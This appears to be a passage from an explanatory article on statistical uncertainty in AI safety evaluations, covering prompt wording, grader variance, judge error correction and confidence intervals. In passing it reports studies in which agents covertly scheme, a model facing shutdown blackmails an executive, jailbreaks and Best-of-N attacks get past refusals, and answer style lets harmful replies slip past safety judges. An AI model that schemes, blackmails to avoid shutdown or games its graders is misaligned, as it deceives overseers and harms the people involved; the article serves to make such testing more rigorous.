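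No version was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original showed a statistically significant difference, and only one of those six was an increase in harmful answers (GPT-4o mini in Chinese).

Zhou and colleagues also reworded 250 harmless prompts. For 6% to 18% of them, depending on the model, the model answered the original wording but refused at least one reworded version. This suggests that rewording can cause refusals as well as remove them. The evidence is limited because three of the four rewriting methods relied on machine translation and all five models are now old.

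### Why reruns don't reveal the problem

As a check, Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests to two of the models five times each. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeat answers (98%) differed in wording, but no request went from a safe answer to a harmful one with either DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o mini. When the researchers reworded the requests, however, 6.2% of them drew a new harmful answer from DeepSeek-V3 and 9.2% from GPT-4o mini. An evaluator who only reran the original requests would have concluded that the results were stable.

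Suppose the bank-account prompt has ten equally reasonable wordings, and a model complies with them 5%, 8%, 12%, 15%, 22%, 27%, 30%, 35%, 41% and 45% of the time. The average is 24%. An evaluator picks the third wording, sends it 1,000 times and gets 120 harmful replies. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1000), or about 1 point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 10% to 14%. That interval is good for the third wording, but its upper end is ten points below the average for all ten. A million runs would only narrow the interval around 12%.

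The evaluator could instead split the same 1,000 runs evenly across ten wordings, with 100 runs each. The estimate would be about 24%, and the differences between wordings would be obvious. If the ten wordings are a random sample of all the ways users might ask, the standard error is about 4.6 points, mostly from the spread between wordings (a standard deviation of 13.9 points, divided by √10). The first test's standard error was only 1 point because it did not include the uncertainty about wording.

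*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measured how often three small models gave way on factual questions under pressure from the prompt, using a standard script and 12 other wordings by two writers. The average rate across the 12 wordings was lower than the rate with the standard script by 13, 22 and 29 points on the three models. Each model had only 23 to 37 eligible questions, but both writers' wordings lowered the rate on all three.

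The shifts were so large partly because every question came with the same pressure text. If a typical wording moves the result on one prompt by 14 points, and 200 prompts each have their own independent wording, the average moves by only about 1 point (14 / √200). But if every prompt shares an instruction that raises compliance by 14 points, the average rises by 14 points however many prompts there are.

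Comparisons can remove some of this shared error. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, compares two conditions under the same prompt, so a wording that makes agents more willing to buy raises both rates and mostly cancels out in the difference between them. Across 24 paraphrases, the ranking of the models stayed close to the original (a median Kendall's tau of 0.82, where 1 is an identical order). The error cancels only to the extent that the wording affects both sides of the comparison equally. Comparing two models under one template is riskier, because Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

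### Altered scenarios

Tests of deception and sabotage often put an agent in a long, detailed story, which gives the evaluator many more choices than a one-line request does. Paraphrasing alone can change some of the results. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed agents in simulated public services with few or no instructions. In an education scenario, one model said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one paraphrase and 100% with another. The models' broader behavior changed less. One model kept producing documents under every wording, while another mostly reread its files. These were small pilots, so the percentages are rough.

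*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) changed the substance of scenarios one part at a time. It used 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task that it can complete honestly, and measured how often the agent schemed, meaning that it covertly pursued another aim. With no pressure and no stated goal beyond the task, the rate was 22–32%, depending on the model. Pressure, such as a threat to replace the agent if it failed, added only 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal in the instructions raised the rate to 74–81%.

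The version with a long-term goal tests something different. One of the sample goals tells the agent to secure its own continued deployment, so an agent that works towards it is partly following instructions. The contrast between the versions is still better evidence than any single rate. The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it during a trial. The judge's accuracy figures also imply that it flagged every run in a sample that humans had checked, including the 17% or so that the humans considered innocent.

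Several studies have altered a 2025 scenario in which a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports blackmail rates of 28% for Gemma 3 12B, 18% for Ministral 8B and 3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Adding three lines of permissive instructions raised Ministral's rate. In *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, the prompt stated the probability of an audit. As that probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 points across three leading models.

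By contrast, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage one and found no harmful action in 48 runs. Even if every run had the same chance of harm, 48 runs without harm would only rule out rates above about 6%. A bigger difficulty is that developers can train their models to behave well in a published scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios.

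Sensitivity to wording also makes comparisons between models less reliable. In a report on its search for misaligned behaviour, Anthropic shows how each behaviour changes in nearby versions of a scenario and describes its frequency estimates as rough. It warns that a model may misbehave less often in the tests partly because the researchers didn't find the version most likely to make it fail. If an evaluator develops a scenario by trial and error on one model, a 0% failure rate for a second model may only mean that nobody adapted the scenario to that model.

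### Mean, range or worst case

An evaluator with results for several wordings has to decide how to summarise them.

| Summary | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mean over wordings | How often does the model comply when people ask in these ways? |
| Range, from lowest to highest | How different could the score have been with another wording? |
| Worst single wording | What is the score if every request uses the most harmful wording? |
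| Share of requests with at least one harmful version | How many requests would succeed for someone who tries every wording? |

The mean across wordings depends on which ones are included. Zhou and colleagues say that their five versions are not a sample from any defined population. One of the five mixes English and Chinese, but few English speakers phrase a fifth of their requests that way. An evaluator who wants to estimate what ordinary users will encounter would do better to draw wordings from real conversations, or weight them by how common they are.

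Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of results across wordings. The range tends to widen as the evaluator tries more wordings, so it means little unless the evaluator also reports how many they tried. The standard deviation across wordings doesn't have this problem.

The worst-case wording suits questions about attackers, who can choose their words. But its observed rate tends to be too high, because chance helps determine which wording looks worst. Suppose a model complies 10% of the time with each of ten wordings, and the evaluator runs each one 100 times. The highest of the ten observed rates will typically be about 15%, even though all the wordings are equally effective. The evaluator can remove this bias by running the apparent worst wording again and reporting only the new runs.

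Mizrahi and colleagues argue that a company building a product should compare models using each model's best prompt, since the company can choose the prompt it will use. The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model completes a hacking task 5% of the time with each of nine wordings and 60% of the time with a tenth. The mean, 10.5%, is the success rate for a user who picks a wording at random, but an attacker who has found the tenth wording will succeed 60% of the time.

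## How much variation comes from the grader?

Grading the same answers again can change a model's score. In one test, between 1% and 7% of a judge's verdicts changed when it received identical material twice. Rewording the judge's instructions can move a model's measured rate of harmful answers by more than 20 percentage points. A judge that wrongly flags a small share of safe answers can also make a rare failure look several times more common than it is.

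### How a judge grades an answer

To grade a reply to the bank-account prompt, the evaluation software sends the judge the prompt, the reply and a set of instructions. The instructions define a harmful reply (for example, one with specific steps that someone could follow) and set a fixed format for the verdict. The software then extracts the word "harmful" or "safe" from the judge's output.

This process adds error in three ways. The judge may give the same reply different verdicts on different runs, its verdicts may depend on how the evaluator worded the instructions, and it may consistently pass or fail too many replies.

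The software must also be able to read the judge's verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used Gemini 3 Flash to judge 300 records of agents' behaviour but could include only 245 in their main comparison, because the model's output was often malformed. Dropping unreadable verdicts makes the test smaller and possibly easier.

### Random changes of verdict

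In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, open-source safety-evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. It called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. On items near the line between pass and fail, up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed with the rest, which is no better than chance.

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 reduced changes in its verdicts between runs but didn't eliminate them. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, verdicts still changed on one or two of seven borderline items, even when Tamba forced the judge to pick the most likely token every time. Because all seven items were borderline, the result doesn't show how often verdicts change on a typical test. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting, so evaluators who use them as judges can't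 reduce the variation this way.

Weng and colleagues provide a broader estimate by running each judge three times on the same records at temperature 0 and counting how often two runs disagreed. The rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model. These rates may be higher than on an ordinary test, because the researchers deliberately included many cases on which human graders had disagreed.

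A changed verdict can also be reasonable when two answers are about equally safe. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some judges changed their verdicts at temperature 0 on which of two answers was safer, and suggests that these judges rated the two answers almost equally.

The software used to call the judge also affects how consistent its ratings are. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating twice for 99.8% of summaries when they called it directly, but for 68.4% when they used an agent program that sent the summaries in batches of fifty and didn't let them set the temperature.

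### The wording of the judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one answer from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the same answers under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm the same way but differed in phrasing, in whether they gave the judge an expert persona, and in whether they told it to assess an answer claim by claim.

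| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from phrasing, and much less from the persona or the claim-by-claim method. The changes didn't cancel out because the same phrasings made the judge stricter towards most of the models. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every set of instructions, but several models in the middle of the ranking changed order.

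Averaged over the models, the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points on copyright requests, but only 4.3 on chemical and biological requests and 3.5 on cybercrime requests. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test and accounted for most of the movement in the overall scores. They also accounted for much of the instability in Larsen's study of refusals. Zhang had no human labels, so could not determine which instructions gave the most accurate rate.

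Weng and colleagues tested whether judges can tell a change of wording from a change of standard. They rewrote a safety policy, had three people check that its meaning was unchanged, and counted how many more verdicts changed than in a plain rerun. Moving the policy's exceptions to a separate section at the front changed an extra 6% to 9% of verdicts for three of the four small judges. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71%, almost all from unsafe to safe. This is a much stronger response, although the paper describes the two as comparable in strength. For GPT-5.6 Sol, rewriting the policy changed no more verdicts than a plain rerun did.

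*JudgeSense* makes a similar correction for random changes across 25 judges and 880 items, but the items don't come from safety tests. Each judge saw an item under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and also saw the same wording twice. Agreement was lower between the two wordings than between repeats, by 18.1 percentage points for coherence ratings, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages.

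The coherence task used a five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the scale into high and low, the loss shrank by 59%. This suggests that a 1-to-5 harm score will be less repeatable than a pass-or-fail verdict from the same judge. Their estimates replace those from an earlier version of the benchmark, which they withdrew. In that version the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked perfect.

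### Why agreement can look too good

Evaluators often check a judge by comparing its verdicts with a human's. The table shows two invented tests of 200 replies, and the judge and the human agree equally often in both.

| | Mostly refusals | Half harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 2 | 96 |
| Only the judge says harmful | 4 | 4 |
| Only the human says harmful | 4 | 4 |
| Both say safe | 190 | 96 |
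| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 94.2% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Kappa is much lower in the first test because it discounts chance agreement, which is high when both graders label 97% of the replies safe. A judge that labeled every reply safe would match the human on 97% of them, more than the real judge did, but its kappa would be 0.

In published safety studies, kappa is often moderate even when raw agreement is high. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89% of labels, with a kappa of 0.62. Zhang also found an average kappa of 0.62 between pairs of instructions given to one judge, and 0.47 when the comparison included different judge models.

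Kappa depends on how common failures are as well as on the judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* raises this problem about statistics based on observed scores in general. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies (its true-positive rate, or TPR) and 5% of safe ones (its false-positive rate, or FPR). Its kappa against a perfect human grader is 0.85 if half the replies are harmful, but 0.25 if only 1% are. TPR and FPR therefore describe the judge more directly than kappa does.

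### Judges that lean one way

Some judges are consistently too strict or too lenient, and this bias can depend on the style of the answer. *Know Thy Judge* found that changing only the style of harmful answers could raise the share that a safety judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A model that writes in a style the judge tends to pass will therefore look safer than an equally harmful model with a different style.

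*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers used five methods of attack on four open-weight models, with 100 requests from HarmBench. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. According to the human labels, only 1,437 of them (22%) were. (The paper's text gives the right counts but swaps the percentages.)

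The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge, for example, was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate on replies from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to the same kind of request. Changing the cut-off between harmful and safe wouldn't have helped much. On replies from Llama, the chance that another judge, JailJudge, gave a harmful reply a higher score than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

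These figures show that judges are unreliable on the suspicious-looking replies that decide whether a jailbreak counts as a success. They don't mean that judges get half of all replies wrong, because the study included only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. That filter removed the plain refusals that most judges would have graded correctly.

The Best-of-N attack is especially likely to benefit from a judge's false positives, because it can try up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and needs the judge to flag only one reply. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 on average, an attack that produced 10,000 harmless replies would still have a 63% chance of being counted as a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

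### How misgrading changes a failure rate

If p is the true failure rate, the judge flags a share TPR of the failures and a share FPR of everything else, so

observed rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of requests, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of safe ones. The observed rate is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged replies are safe. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the observed rate falls only to 5.4%.

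The same judge makes a very unsafe model look safer than it is. When 60% of replies are harmful, it flags 56% of replies as harmful, because the harmful replies it misses outnumber the safe ones it wrongly flags. The two kinds of error cancel when one third of replies are harmful, although many individual verdicts are still wrong.

Solving the equation for p recovers the true rate:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

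In the example, (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) gives 1%. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language model judges.

The correction needs a TPR and an FPR, which the evaluator has to estimate from replies that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates as well as in the test itself. If the judge grades n replies, and people have separately labelled n₁ harmful and n₀ safe ones, the squared standard error of p is approximately

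[observed × (1 − observed) / n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR) / n₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / n₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Suppose the judge grades 2,000 replies, and the evaluator has human labels for another 50 harmful and 200 safe ones. With a perfect judge, the standard error would be 0.2 percentage points. With this judge, it would be 0.6 points if the evaluator knew its error rates exactly, and 1.9 points if the evaluator had to estimate them from the labeled replies. The corrected estimate of 1% would have a 95% interval from below zero to almost 5%.

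Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false positive rate, because 99% of the replies are safe and a small error in that rate applies to all of them. The evaluator would need human labels for about 16,000 safe replies, eight times as many replies as the test contains, to reduce that part of the standard error to 0.2 points.

Corrected rates can even be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the study estimated one error rate from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

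Weak judges make the problem worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance scales with the inverse square of TPR − FPR. This difference is 0.2 for a judge that flags 60% of harmful replies and 40% of safe ones, compared with 0.85 for the judge in the example. That change alone makes the standard error more than four times as large.

The same paper warns against using one pair of judge error rates to correct several models' scores. Suppose two models both fail 1% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of the first model's safe replies and 8% of the second's, perhaps because of that model's style. If the evaluator measured the judge's false positive rate on the first model and applied it to both, the corrected failure rates would be 1% and 4.5%.

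### Testing against a limit with an imperfect judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address a narrower problem, which is how to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit when most of the labels come from a judge. Their method has four steps:

1. People label a small random sample of the model's replies, and the judge grades the same replies. This gives estimates of the TPR and FPR.
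2. The evaluator converts the limit, α, into the rate that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, which is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
3. The evaluator lowers this figure by a safety margin that covers the uncertainty in both sets of labels.
4. The judge grades a large set of replies, and the model passes only if its observed rate is below the lowered figure.

With a margin of 1.645 standard errors, a model at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. This assumes that the labelled sample is large enough for the usual approximations and that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both sets.

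The margin makes safe models more likely to fail the test. Suppose the limit is 5% harmful replies, the judge has the error rates from the earlier example and grades 10,000 replies, and people have labelled 50 harmful and 200 safe replies. A model at the limit would have an observed rate of 9.25%, and the margin lowers the pass mark to about 6.8%. A model that gives harmful replies 3% of the time would typically have an observed rate of 7.55%, and would pass only about 30% of the time. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the pass mark would be about 8.8% and the same model would pass almost every time. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap", and only more human labels or reliable prior knowledge of the judge's error rates can narrow it.

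Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and test the human labels alone. Their example judge makes the test more powerful when the model fails 20% of the time and the limit is 25%, but less powerful when the model fails 1% of the time and the limit is 5%. In the second case, the judge would make the test less powerful even with an FPR of zero, because 250 randomly chosen replies would include only two or three failures, too few to estimate the TPR.

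Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations can break down when failures are rare. Prediction-powered inference, another family of methods, often had more statistical power in their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot replies. These methods use human labels to correct the judge's average directly, without modelling its two error rates, so they reveal less about how the judge errs.

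### What averaging can and can't fix

Averaging repeated verdicts is an effective way to reduce random variation from the grader. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of scores for one reply rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the replies about equally well at all three temperatures (a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended level of sycophancy). The replies were fairly easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels.

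Averaging repeated verdicts reduces a judge's random variation but doesn't remove its bias. If a judge grades 1,000 safe replies, always flagging 30 of them, flagging another 40 half the time and never flagging the rest, one round of grading produces 50 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Averaging 25 verdicts for each reply reduces the standard deviation to 0.6, but the average is still 50, so a model that never fails gets a failure rate of about 5% almost every time. Taking the majority verdict instead would still flag the 30 replies that the judge always flags, and would almost certainly flag any safe reply that the judge flags 70% of the time.

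Grading with several prompts can reduce errors specific to one wording. On a set of toxic comments, Feng and colleagues found that combining prompts gave a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than either of two single prompts.

Adding different judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that the other three had all misgraded. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's analysis of nine leading judges, whose errors overlapped so much that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

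## How should the uncertainty of a safety score be calculated and reported?

The error bar on a score, like the true score, depends on which repetitions of the measurement count as equivalent. In the refusal test where a model refused 94% of 200 prompts, an evaluator can estimate the refusal rate on those prompts or on all harmful requests of that kind, and the second estimate needs a wider interval. Neither interval includes error from the wording or the grader unless the evaluator varies those too.

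### These items or items like them?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named these two targets in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions similar to them "generalized accuracy". The same distinction applies to refusal rates. A developer checking its patch for 200 known jailbreaks wants benchmark accuracy, while someone who uses a refusal rate to describe the model in general usually wants generalized accuracy.

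The statistics of generalized accuracy assume that the test items are a random draw from a larger, unseen set of questions, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls a "super-population". In practice, people write the prompts or collect them from earlier tests rather than drawing them at random. The super-population is therefore whatever the same people would have produced if they had started again, which may not match what users send.

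A confidence interval around an AdvBench score only covers requests like the ones in AdvBench. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers send.

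### How items and runs combine

Miller splits the result of one run on item i into two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the model's average score on the item over many runs, and ε_i is the random difference between one run's score and that average. On a pass-or-fail item, x_i is the probability of passing and ε_i has variance x_i(1 − x_i). If the evaluator runs the item K times and averages the results, the variance from random differences between runs falls to x_i(1 − x_i)/K, while x_i stays the same.

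Items also differ from one another. Under random sampling, x_i varies from item to item with some variance Var(x), and this adds to the variance from luck. Averaging over n independent items divides the total by n:

variance of the score = (Var(x) + average of x(1 − x) / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of the score's variance. When estimating accuracy on the benchmark itself, the items are fixed, so Var(x) drops out and only the variance between runs remains.

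In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of x is then 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so Var(x) is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With 100 items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs per item (K) | For these 100 items | For the wider class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
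| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

With enough runs, the evaluator can learn the model's score on these 100 items almost exactly. But more runs cannot reduce the standard error for the wider class of items below 2.9 points (√(1/12 / 100)), because another 100 items would have been somewhat harder or easier. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work by Keller and colleagues, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

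To calculate the standard error for the wider class, the evaluator averages the K runs on each item, takes the standard deviation of the n averages and divides it by √n. This includes both sources of variance automatically, even when K is 1. For the fixed items, if p_i is the observed success rate on item i, the standard error is

√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / (K − 1)) / n

which needs at least two runs per item. Evaluators who use the simpler calculation for benchmark accuracy will get intervals that are too wide, as NIST notes.

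Pooling all the runs is a worse mistake. If an evaluator ran 100 items ten times each and treated the 1,000 results as independent, the standard error in Miller's example would be 1.6 points, half the correct 3.2. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, notes that the Inspect software handles repeated runs correctly.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove random variation between runs, because doing so changes the true score and may not reduce the standard error. On a true-or-false test, for example, the model's chances of answering each item correctly might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to get each item either right or wrong, and the variance of those chances, Var(x), triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100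 items, the standard error for the wider class is then 5.0 points, however many runs the evaluator does.

Keller and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In its common form, it estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item, much like the item response formula for capabilities. Because it uses every AI model's results to estimate which items are hard, it can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues found narrower intervals in simulations and with 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks.

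The GLMM can also separate how much results vary between questions from how much a model's results vary on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy tasks, their results on the table tasks varied more between questions and less on any single question.

The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions about the data, such as how item difficulties are distributed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of agent leaderboards, recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods when data are sparse, and point estimates from a GLMM only when coverage is dense. For several of the benchmarks it examined, the data were consistent with no real difference between the models, which point estimates alone would not have shown.

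### Items that come in families

The formula divides by n because it assumes that each item is drawn independently. Safety prompts often aren't, because many are versions of the same few templates. If a model refuses one version of the bank-account prompt, it will probably refuse the other nine, so the ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

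design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose the 200 refusal prompts come from 20 templates with ten versions each.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent prompts | Standard error of the 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 1.7 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 2.3 points |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 26 | 4.6 points |

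The last value of ρ comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which used a set of school maths problems containing many versions of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much a small maths model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 templates and one version of each, but 9.2 points with ten templates and ten versions of each. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. There is no reason to expect the same ρ in a refusal test, but reusing templates can clearly add a lot of uncertainty.

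Evaluators can estimate the extra variance from their own results. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of items in the same family:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j within the same family, and s̄ is the overall score. If items in a family tend to score on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

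This method needs a good number of families because it estimates how much families differ by comparing the ones in the test. In Qiu's test with ten templates, a version that resamples whole templates produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 85% of the time. On sets of 40 programming tasks from only two code repositories, resampling repositories lowered this coverage to 53%, and with one repository it was zero. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval to match, which raised its coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated sets in both benchmarks. The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, with coverage as low as 76%.

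Differences between groups of prompts don't add error if every edition of a test has the same mix of groups. For example, if every edition of a refusal test has 50 fraud prompts and 50 weapons prompts, the difference between fraud and weapons can't make one edition harder than another. Qiu shows this with a maths benchmark that has no templates. Scores varied a lot when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, but ordinary intervals were right 99% of the time when the mix was fixed.

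### Comparing two models

When two models take the same test, a hard item is often hard for both, and its difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. With a correlation of r between the models' results on each item, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. In an invented example, Model A refuses 188 of 200 prompts (94%) and Model B refuses 180 (90%).

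| | B refuses | B complies |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 178 | 10 |
| A complies | 2 | 10 |

If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the standard error of the four-point difference is 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 9.3. Subtracting the results prompt by prompt reduces the standard error to 1.7 points and gives an interval from 0.6 to 7.4, which excludes zero. The 188 prompts on which the models agree provide no evidence about which is safer. Of the other 12, A refused ten and B refused two. The correlation between the two models' results in this table is 0.62.

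Miller also gives a formula for the number of items a comparison needs. If V is the variance of the item-by-item difference and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. In Miller's example, V is 1/9, and detecting a three-point difference takes 969 items. In the refusal example, V is 0.058, so the test would need about 290 prompts to detect a true four-point difference 80% of the time. The evaluator found the difference with 200 prompts, which gave a less than 80% chance of detecting it.

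### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators shouldn't use this interval with fewer than a few hundred items.

The problem is clearest when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. An agent that fails all ten runs of a task has an estimated success rate of 0 and an estimated standard error of √(0 × 1 / 10) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If it succeeds in one of the ten runs, the interval runs from −9% to 29%.

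Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, drawing thousands of datasets of each size from models whose true success rates they knew. Even with 100 items, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results many times, did no better, partly because resampling a set of runs that all failed produces only failures.

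They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval asks which true rates could plausibly have produced the observed result, and uses the standard error at each of those rates instead of the observed one. With an observed rate p, n trials and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true rate before the test. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely under the prior, then after k successes in n trials the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The middle 95% of that distribution is a 95% credible interval.

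| Successes in 10 runs | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0% | 0–28% | 0–28% |
| 3 | 2–58% | 11–60% | 11–61% |
| 6 | 30–90% | 31–83% | 31–83% |

The two recommended intervals are nearly identical here, though they mean different things. If an evaluator reports 95% confidence intervals for many tests, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate. A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate in this one case, given the prior.

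Bayesian intervals depend on the choice of prior. In their main simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same flat distribution they used as the prior, which favours the Bayesian method. When they repeated the simulations with true rates that didn't match the prior, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the usual interval. It also extends more easily to families of items and paired comparisons, where they found that the usual corrections failed on small samples. For a single pass rate, the Wilson interval is just as good and doesn't need a prior.

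Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, so the two papers mainly differ about how many is enough. Evaluators of pass-or-fail tests don't need to settle this, because the Wilson interval takes no extra work and is suitable for tests of any size.

### Three completions out of ten

Ten runs can establish little, as UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and was the first model to complete it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had completed it in six of ten.

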